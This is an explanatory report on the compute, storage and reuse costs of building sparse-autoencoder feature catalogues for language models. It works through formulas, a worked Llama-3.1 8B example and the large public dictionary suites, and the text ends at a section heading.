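# The cost of interpreting production AI models, and whether feature catalogues must be rebuilt for each new one

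## What a feature catalogue is and why its cost matters

A feature catalogue is a list of concepts that a language model represents internally. For each concept, it records the matching pattern of internal activity, a label in plain words, and some evidence that the label is right. Catalogues come from mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, lists several ways developers could use a good catalogue, such as watching for a particular concept while the model runs, or turning a concept up or down to change the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

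Making a catalogue takes a good deal of work, since a developer has to train a second network on the model's internal activity and then label and check the result. The finished catalogue describes only that model. This leads to the objections that catalogues cost too much for routine use and that developers must rebuild them for each new model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that cost also matters for safety because money and effort spent on interpretability are not available for other safeguards.

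### Activations and layers

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which is a vector (a list) of $d$ numbers. In Pythia-70M, a small open model popular in research, $d$ is 512, and in the larger Pythia-410M it is 1,024.

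Each layer has two main components. The attention module moves information between tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

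where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its contribution. The residual stream at any layer is therefore the initial encoding of the token plus everything that the components so far have added. Researchers can take activations from this stream or from inside an MLP, whose individual hidden units are the model's neurons. The model under study is the subject model, as distinct from the tools that researchers train on it.

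### Why single neurons seemed the wrong unit

Some neurons in a model have a clear meaning, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. In a small model that Bricken and colleagues examined, one neuron fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make it hard to interpret a model by going through its neurons one at a time and noting what makes each one fire.

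The usual explanation is superposition. It assumes that the model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active on any one token, the small overlaps between them do little harm, so a model can represent many more features than it has dimensions. As a result, each neuron takes part in many features, and its activity alone reflects a mix of concepts.

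Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features never occur together. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, although nothing is in superposition. The case against using neurons as the unit of analysis is also less settled than it was. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned dictionaries.

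### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, researchers can try to recover them from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues developed the approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), at about the same time as the Anthropic group.

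The first step is harvesting: researchers run the subject model over a large body of text and collect the activations. An SAE then has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI,

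$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the $n$ entries of $z$ is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction in activation space. Together the latents form the dictionary. Training minimises

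$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

To separate features in superposition, a dictionary needs more entries than the layer has dimensions. But infinitely many combinations of those entries would then add up to the same activation, so the method must also require nearly all strengths to be zero to have a chance of picking out the right one. In the Anthropic experiment, the layer had 512 neurons, and the dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries and were trained on 8 billion activations.

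The penalty on $z$ has a side effect: it also shrinks the latents that ought to be active. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced it with a rule called TopK,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction term alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of hunting for a value of $\lambda$ that happens to produce it. Common choices of $k$ run from 32 to about 150. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used 64.

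An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let the layer have four dimensions and the dictionary six latents, with $k = 3$ and the offset at zero. The token is a verb in a French court judgment, and its activation is $x = (5.1,\ 2.9,\ 2.0,\ 2.2)$. Suppose the encoder gives the six latents scores of 4.0, 3.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps the first three:

| Label of latent | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
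|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 4.0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0) |
| Legal language | 3.0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Past tense | 1.0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1.0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to $\hat{x} = (5.0,\ 3.0,\ 2.0,\ 2.0)$, and the reconstruction loss is $0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.06$. Legal language contributes 3.0 to the first number in the activation and French contributes 2.0, so someone who read that number alone would find it polysemantic.

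The labels in the example are correct by assumption. In practice, training rewards only reconstruction and sparsity, so a latent may not match a feature that the subject model uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers call a dictionary entry a "latent" for this reason, since "feature" already has several meanings. There is some evidence that latents are at least easier to interpret than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, found that randomly chosen latents were significantly more interpretable on average than randomly chosen neurons.

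Transcoders and crosscoders, which are related to SAEs, also produce dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's release of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, explains that a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers, or of several models, from one shared set of latents.

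### How much of the model a dictionary captures

The standard measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many tokens. A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A value of 0.8046, to take the example in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), means that the reconstruction preserves 80.46% of the variance.

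To test whether the missing variance matters to the subject model, researchers replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. The result depends a great deal on the measure used. Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of a dictionary with 16 million latents into OpenAI's GPT-4. On a scale where 0% is the loss when zeros replace the activation and 100% is the loss of the intact model, the dictionary scored 98.2%. But replacing the activation with zeros damages the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated that a language model that predicts as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction in place would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining computation to train. This second figure gives a much better idea of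 what the dictionary misses.

Coverage is the share of the concepts represented in the model that a catalogue contains, and neither measure captures it. A concept that comes up once in ten million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average variance or the average loss, so a dictionary could omit it and still score well. Nobody can compute coverage directly, because nobody has a full list of the model's concepts. Good reconstruction also does not guarantee understanding. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token would explain nothing, even though it could reconstruct everything perfectly by having an entry for every possible activation.

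### From a dictionary to a catalogue

A trained dictionary is a set of numbered, unlabelled directions. Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. Training an SAE completes only the first step. In this report, "feature catalogue" means a dictionary whose latents have been labelled and whose labels have been checked for accuracy.

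The early work of Cunningham and colleagues shows why the definition should include the checks. They gave GPT-4 text on which a latent was active and asked it to describe what the passages had in common. A language model then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly the latent would fire on other text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. For the first five latents in one dictionary, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The label about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. The label with the negative score, about actions performed by a subject or object, did not help predict when its latent fired. All five descriptions read plausibly, so readers could not have identified the poor ones without the scores.

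That procedure tests a label only against the text that activates the latent. A separate check tests how the latent affects the model's output. When the same researchers removed the contribution of a latent that fired on apostrophes, the model's prediction of the letter "s" worsened most, as expected if the model used the latent to complete words like "let's". Barez and colleagues recommend asking whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it affects anything else. Checking five latents this way takes an afternoon, but current dictionaries have thousands or millions.

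### The argument from cost

The first objection to catalogues, set out in full, has four premises:

1. A catalogue needs harvesting, training, labelling and checking.
2. The bill for this work rises with the size of the subject model and with the coverage wanted.
3. Safety work needs high coverage.
4. The bill recurs with every new model.

The conclusion is that catalogues cost too much for routine use.

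Training is a substantial job because, according to Sharkey and colleagues, each layer to be interpreted needs its own network, typically with more parameters than the subject model has at that layer. They add that nobody knows whether the cost grows faster or more slowly than the model. Gao and colleagues found in experiments that, with $k$ fixed, larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

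Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no mechanism for deception. Such a mechanism could still be in the other 70%. A catalogue that covers enough of a model to study how it handles French may therefore cover too little to declare the model safe.

The premises also omit the standard by which the cost is "too much". That standard could be the cost of training the subject model, the safety benefit of the catalogue, or the price of a simpler tool that does the same job. A catalogue could cost very little compared with training the model and still be far too expensive compared with the simpler tool.

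### The argument from rebuilding

The second objection is about reuse. When researchers read neurons directly, they could repeat the same reading on a later checkpoint (a saved state of the model during or after training) or on another model with the same architecture, and compare the results. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) counts this among the things that the field gave up when it turned to learned decompositions. The argument that a catalogue has to start afresh each time goes as follows:

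1. The directions in a dictionary are vectors in one model's own coordinates.
2. The contents of a dictionary depend on the run that made it.
3. Further training changes the subject model's features.
4. Different models have different features.

Therefore each new checkpoint or model needs a new catalogue.

A latent is defined in the coordinates of one model's activation space. A latent from Pythia-70M is a list of 512 numbers, so we cannot compare it with an activation of 1,024 numbers. Equal dimensions help little, because the residual stream has no preferred axes and nothing makes separately trained models represent "legal language" in the same direction. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) calls the usual kind of SAE, trained in a single model's own activation space, "native".

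One complaint about sparse autoencoders is that the features they learn often vary across training runs and sparsity levels, which makes interpretations hard to transfer and reuse (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). The features also depend on the text used to harvest activations. According to Sharkey and colleagues, dictionaries trained on general pretraining text mostly lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat-formatted text have one.

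The remaining premises concern the subject model. Features shift during training, and researchers already make use of this. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SAEs as particularly effective for tracking such shifts from one training stage to the next. Barez and colleagues distinguish two claims about whether separate models share features. Weak universality holds that models arrive at similar algorithms, possibly with different internal representations, while strong universality holds that the representations themselves converge. They find better support for the weak claim. If only that claim is true, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another.

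These premises would limit reuse of a catalogue to different degrees. If two models had the same features in different coordinates, a developer could in principle reuse the catalogue by translating between the coordinates, but translation would not help if the second model lacked the features. The conclusion that a new catalogue is needed may also be too strong, since a developer could perhaps keep most of the labels and retrain or recheck the rest.

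The argument from cost depends on the claim that developers must pay again for each new model, which is true only if little of the previous catalogue can be reused. If a developer could carry most of a catalogue forward, even a very expensive first catalogue might be affordable, because its cost would be spread over every later model that used it.

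## The compute and storage needed for one catalogue

To build a catalogue, computers first collect the model's activations, store them and train the dictionary on them. The compute or storage needed for each step follows a simple formula, so a developer can estimate the requirements for a new model before starting. The formulas below measure compute in operations, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition.

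### Harvesting

Most of the arithmetic in harvesting consists of multiplying activations by the subject model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with $N$ parameters therefore needs about

$$C_{\text{harvest}} = 2N$$

operations to take one token through all its layers, which is called a forward pass. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention modules, which add little unless the text is very long. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, $N$ counts only the parameters that the token uses.

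Because a forward pass goes through every layer, harvesting activations from all of them takes no more arithmetic than harvesting from the last one. A developer who needs only the middle layer can stop there and avoid about half the arithmetic.

Harvesting is also faster per token than ordinary use of a model. A model has to generate text one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it, but it can process existing text in parallel. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company harvested activations this way from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Its engineers adapted software built for serving models to customers and ran it only on existing text. A machine with eight GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) harvested activations from one layer at 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such machines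 collected 3 billion activations in six hours, using 480 GPU-hours.

Real runs take longer than the formula predicts because it counts only arithmetic, and a real run also takes time to move data. Kimi K2 Thinking uses about 32 billion parameters per token, so 3 billion tokens need $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Over 480 GPU-hours, that is about 110 trillion operations per second on each GPU, well below the peak speed of current data-centre chips.

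### Training the dictionary

A dictionary with $M$ latents for activations of $d$ numbers has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix, each with $dM$ entries. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, list six major computations in each training step. Two of them run the SAE forwards. The other four compute gradients, which show how to change each number to reduce the loss. In a plain implementation, each computation involves every entry of a $d \times M$ matrix once, with one multiplication and one addition per entry:

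| Computation | Plain cost per token | Cost with sparse routines |
|---|---|---|
| Score all the latents (encoder) | $2dM$ | $2dM$ |
| Rebuild the activation (decoder) | $2dM$ | about $2dk$ |
| Gradient for the decoder matrix | $2dM$ | about $2dk$ |
| Gradient for the latent strengths | $2dM$ | about $2dk$ |
| Gradient for the encoder matrix | $2dM$ | about $2dk$ |
| Gradient for the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ | $2dM$ | at most about $2dk$ |

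The plain cost adds up to

$$C_{\text{dictionary}} = 6 \times 2dM = 12dM$$

operations per token. The last column shows what happens when the software takes advantage of TopK. With all but $k$ of the latents at zero, most of the arithmetic in the last five rows multiplies by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote routines that skip it. They could not skip the first row, because the SAE has to score every latent to find the strongest ones. With $k$ in the tens or low hundreds and $M$ above 100,000, the total falls to little more than $2dM$, about a sixth of the plain cost.

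The plain formula can be checked against timings from *Gemma Scope*. Google DeepMind took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations for a dictionary of 131,072 latents, using eight TPUv3 chips running at 50.8% of their peak speed. Each chip's peak is about 123 trillion operations per second, so the batch required about $2.2 \times 10^{13}$ operations. If the dictionary was for Gemma 2 9B, where $d$ is 3,584, the formula gives $2.3 \times 10^{13}$.

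### Storing the activations

If each of the $d$ numbers in an activation takes $b$ bytes, then $T$ tokens need

$$S = d \times b \times T$$

bytes for each layer. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, used two bytes per number when they trained dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. Google DeepMind used four for Gemma 2, and 8 billion activations from one position in the 9B model took about 100 TiB (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Storage grows with the number of layers, whereas the arithmetic for harvesting does not.

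A developer could avoid storage by feeding activations straight into training and then discarding them, but every later attempt, perhaps with a different dictionary size or sparsity, would have to run the subject model again. *Gemma Scope* reports that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. The saving depends on disk prices and the number of layers. One forward pass can supply activations for every layer, so if the developer would otherwise train dictionaries for 32 layers at once, storing all 32 layers takes 32 times the disk space of one layer but saves the same amount of computation. The disks must also be fast, because training one dictionary on Gemma 2 9B uses more than 1 GiB of activations per second.

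### A worked example

The following figures are calculated for a hypothetical project on Llama-3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$. Each layer gets one dictionary with $M = 131{,}072$ latents, trained on activations from 1.28 billion tokens, stored at two bytes per number.

| | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting, operations per token | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ |
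| Dictionary training, operations per token | $6.4 \times 10^{9}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Dictionary training, in forward passes | 0.4 | 13 |
| The same with sparse routines | 0.07 | 2 |
| Storage | 10.5 TB | 336 TB |

For one layer, harvesting takes more compute than training the dictionary. For the full suite, training takes more, because the 32 dictionaries share one harvest but each needs its own training. The full suite takes about $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations without sparse routines.

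Pretraining the model took about $6N$ operations per token, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, which gives $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The suite took about 0.04% as much compute, mainly because pretraining used more than 10,000 times as many tokens.

To convert operations into hours, we need a measured training speed. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a Goodfire study by chanind-goodfire, timed training steps on an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. One of the faster settings took 0.127 seconds to process 4,096 activations of 2,304 numbers each for a dictionary of 262,144 latents. By the formula, this is about $2.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. At that speed, the Llama suite would take about 340 GPU-hours and cost roughly $1,000 at an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour.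 The stored activations would fill 14 hard drives of 24 TB each.

These figures cover a single successful attempt, with one dictionary per layer and no experiments to find good settings. Even a hundred such attempts would use only 4% as much compute as pretraining the subject model, so by that standard the compute for a modest dictionary suite is hard to call excessive.

### What the large open suites used

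Research suites can need much more compute and storage than the example. *Gemma Scope* used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and about 20 pebibytes of storage (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). It contains more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately. Google DeepMind trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

Applying the formula $12dM$ to every dictionary in the release, and assuming five sparsity levels for each, gives about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Training GPT-3 took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$, so the estimate is close to the reported fifth. The few dictionaries with a million latents account for about 30% of the estimate.

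Google pretrained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion, which took about $4.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the $6N$ rule. Training the dictionaries therefore took about 13% as much compute as pretraining the two models they mainly describe, over 300 times the share in the Llama example. Much of the difference comes from choices that suit a research release. Google DeepMind covered three positions in each layer, used about six times as many tokens for most dictionaries, and repeated the training at several sparsity levels so that other researchers could compare them. A company that needed one dictionary per layer for its own use could skip much of this.

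The successor is larger. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. It covers all sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat versions. The formula gives six operations per dictionary parameter per token. If each parameter were trained on 8 billion tokens, the most common figure in the first release, the suite would need about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations without sparse routines. That is about 2% of the compute needed to pretrain the largest Gemma 3 model on its 14 trillion tokens. This estimate is rougher than the one for the first suite because the number of tokens is assumed.

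The other large suites cover models from Meta and Alibaba. The table compares the four releases, the most recent of which is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

| Suite | Subject models | Positions | Latents per dictionary | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, part of 27B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 2,000 dictionaries |
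| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1 8B | The same three, plus transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 | 256 dictionaries |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | The same three, plus transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 1 trillion parameters |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | 544 dictionaries (arithmetic) |

A suite of dictionaries can easily have more parameters than the model it describes. The 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B have about 172 billion parameters in total, more than twenty times as many as the model. Training them takes about as much arithmetic per token as 64 forward passes of the model, compared with 13 in the worked example, because they cover four positions at two sizes.

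Mixture-of-experts models reduce the compute needed for harvesting, but not for training the dictionaries. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *Qwen-Scope*, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so harvesting takes little compute. The compute for training depends on $d$ and $M$. Training the suite's widest dictionaries on all 48 layers takes about as much compute per token as 26 forward passes. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the figure is about 6.

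Once a team has published a suite, other people can use it without paying for the training again. The Qwen Team used its dictionaries to find overlap between benchmarks, classify toxic text and reduce unwanted switches between languages, among other things. But *Gemma Scope* and *Qwen-Scope* used private training text, which makes their dictionaries hard to reproduce. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a public dataset to train dictionaries for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Outsiders cannot harvest activations from a closed model, so its developer has to pay for the first catalogue.

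### Dictionaries that span several layers

The formulas so far treat each layer separately, but a feature may extend over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder deals with this by letting a latent read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Each latent then needs a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. In a model with $L$ layers this averages $(L+1)/2$ directions per latent, so the cost becomes

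$$C_{\text{cross-layer}} = 6dM\left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

operations per token, where $M$ is now the total number of latents across all the layers.

For Gemma 2 2B, with 26 layers, 2 million latents and 1 billion tokens, this comes to $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or a little over 200 hours on an H100 at half its peak speed. For Gemma 2 9B, with 42 layers, 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, it comes to about $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or roughly 4,000 hours, which is still under 2% of the compute used to pretrain the 9B model.

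The arithmetic and the number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder both grow with the square of the number of layers if the number of latents per layer stays the same. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that sparse routines reduced the growth in arithmetic to roughly linear. The parameters still grow quadratically, and the team had to split them across many chips. The team released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

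The team also reduced the training time by starting from finished single-layer dictionaries. Simply joining these produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often have latents for the same concept. The researchers therefore selected latents layer by layer, and each time they chose one, they ruled out the most similar ones in later layers. At the end of training, the latents of one such crosscoder still pointed in much the same directions as at the start, which suggests that much of what it needed to learn was already in the single-layer dictionaries.

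### Replaying a small set of activations

Storage is the easiest requirement to reduce. In the worked example, training uses 1.28 billion different activations once each. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested whether a smaller set would be enough if training repeated it several times. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of different activations, mostly on the middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B.

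Very small sets gave poor results. With a budget of 128 million tokens and a dictionary of 16,000 latents, 1 million different activations gave an explained variance of 0.580, compared with 0.639 for fresh activations throughout. But the gain from adding activations soon levelled off. For the largest budget, the smallest sets within 0.005 of the best explained variance were:

| Latents | Different activations | Passes over the set | Storage |
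|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB, so the saving is 8- to 64-fold. The required set doubles each time the dictionary doubles, so large dictionaries benefit least. Koriagin and colleagues saw the same levelling-off at other layers, in three Qwen3 models, and on mathematical text and computer code. The saving also depends on how much loss is acceptable. At a budget of 640 million tokens, halving the tolerance cut the saving for the largest dictionary from 8-fold to 4-fold.

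Replay also saves some computation because the subject model processes less text. For one layer in the Llama example, replaying a set of 160 million activations would reduce the total arithmetic by a factor of about 2.7. For all 32 layers, the reduction is only about 6%, because most of the arithmetic goes into training the dictionaries. These figures are idealised, and Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time.

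The smaller set may leave out rare concepts. If a concept appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that it is missing from a set of $U$ activations is $(1-p)^U$. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 20% chance of being absent from a set of 160 million. With 1.28 billion tokens, the chance is about 3 in a million. The dictionary cannot learn a concept that never occurs in the set, however many passes are made. Missing a rare concept would barely change explained variance, so the tests that support replay provide little evidence about the rare concepts that a safety team might most want to find. Fresh activations may not help much, since even the full 1.28 billion would contain a one-in-100-million concept only about 13 times.

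### Using less precise numbers

A single GPU's memory limits the size of the dictionary it can train. A dictionary with 1,048,576 latents for Gemma 2 2B has about 4.8 billion parameters. Training also requires storing a gradient for each parameter, and Adam, the usual training algorithm, adds two running averages per parameter. At four bytes per number, the parameters, gradients and averages take 77 GB, which leaves little room for activations on an 80 GB H100.

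chanind-goodfire compared eleven ways of storing or multiplying some of the numbers with fewer bits. With two-byte parameters and one-byte running averages, the memory needed at 262,144 latents fell from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB, and each step ran 1.4 times as fast. Another technique recalculates large intermediate results instead of keeping them, which halved the memory again but made the steps 31% to 39% slower. With both in place, a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents trained on one H100, with the subject model on the same GPU and no stored activations. At the measured speed, a billion tokens would take about 53 hours. The run lasted only 200 steps, however, and the quality tests stopped at 524,288 latents.

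On ordinary text, the lower-precision dictionaries matched the full-precision ones to within the accuracy of a benchmark of 113 classification tasks. But one-byte running averages increased the reconstruction error 23-fold on unusually large activations, such as those at the start of each sequence, which the study had deliberately left out of the training data. Stochastic rounding reduced this error to about twice the full-precision level, because it randomly rounds up some of the very small updates that ordinary rounding discards, which preserves them on average. It made each step only 1.6% slower.

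Developers often exclude sequence-start activations from a catalogue anyway. The Qwen Team, for example, filtered out extremely large activations, many of them from the first token. The failure still matters for safety work because the standard benchmark did not detect it and a monitor may need to handle inputs unlike those in its training data.

### Sending each activation to part of the dictionary

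Even with sparse routines, the encoder must still score every latent, which takes a lot of computation. Switch SAEs, introduced by Mudide and colleagues, avoid most of this work by dividing the dictionary into smaller SAEs called experts. A small routing network assigns each activation to one expert, and the encoder scores only that expert's latents. With 16 experts of equal size, the encoder does about a sixteenth of the work.

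In tests on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. But they reconstructed activations less well than ordinary SAEs with the same number of latents. One likely reason is that different experts learn duplicate latents. For example, if the router sends legal texts to one expert and recipes to another, each expert needs its own latent for French, because both kinds of text can be in French. Mudide and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of the latents were near-copies of others, whereas ordinary TopK SAEs had almost none. A developer would have to label these copies or find a way to merge them.

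The quality gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew, which is encouraging for large models. But the main experiments used activations of only 768 numbers, and the method worked less well on attention and MLP outputs than on the residual stream.

### A short final stage of training on the model's predictions

Even a small reconstruction error may change the subject model's predictions. End-to-end training addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the model and penalising changes in its predictions. It produces better dictionaries for the same amount of data, but needs much more compute.

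Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, explains the difference using six dictionaries for a middle layer. End-to-end training runs the model twice and sends gradients back through it, which takes about four times as much compute as a forward pass. It also runs the whole model instead of stopping halfway, which doubles the compute. The six dictionaries can no longer share one harvest of activations, which multiplies it by up to six. Together these factors multiply the compute needed to run the subject model by up to 48.

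Karvonen instead trains in the usual way and uses the end-to-end method only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20% to 50% of the gap between the intact model's prediction loss and its loss with the reconstruction in place. On Gemma 2 2B, it usually matched full end-to-end training in about half the time, but it did worse when only 20 latents were active per token. For one layer in the Llama example, the final stage would add about 6% to the total arithmetic.

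Better predictions did not always make the latents more useful. On the SAEBench tests, some dictionaries got better at isolating known concepts, but scores fell on a test of removing misleading associations from a classifier. McDougall and colleagues used the short final stage for only a few selected dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2.

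## How the cost grows with model size and with completeness

The cost of a feature catalogue rises fairly slowly with the size of the subject model, and much faster with how many of the model's concepts the developer wants it to contain. Most of the doubt about whether developers can afford catalogues comes from the cost of making them more complete.

### The same dictionary on a larger model

Suppose a developer trains the modest suite from the earlier worked example, with 131,072 latents per layer and 1.28 billion tokens, on the smallest and the largest of Meta's Llama-3.1 models:

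| | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 405B | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 405 billion | 51× |
| Numbers per activation, $d$ | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4× |
| Layers, $L$ | 32 | 126 | 4× |
| Harvesting, operations per token | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{11}$ | 51× |
| Training all dictionaries, operations per token | $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{12}$ | 16× |
| Whole suite, as a share of pretraining compute | 0.04% | 0.014% | 0.4× |

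Most of a transformer's parameters sit in matrices whose height and width both grow with $d$. A dictionary has one side that grows with $d$ and one side, the number of latents $M$, that the developer chooses. If larger models become wider and deeper in the same proportion, the number of parameters $N$ grows as $d^3$, so that

$$C_{\text{one layer}} \propto d \propto N^{1/3}, \qquad C_{\text{all layers}} \propto L\,d \propto N^{2/3}$$

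for the training of the dictionaries. Harvesting grows in line with $N$, as pretraining does for a fixed number of tokens. A full suite therefore becomes cheaper relative to the model it describes.

However, a dictionary of the same size does a worse job on a larger model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues mentioned earlier, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. In Koriagin and colleagues' experiments on two Qwen3 models, a dictionary of 32,000 latents reached an explained variance of 0.796 on the 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.743 on the 8-billion-parameter one. A developer who wants equal quality on a larger model therefore has to enlarge the dictionary too, so the cost no longer grows only mildly with model size.

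### A larger dictionary on the same model

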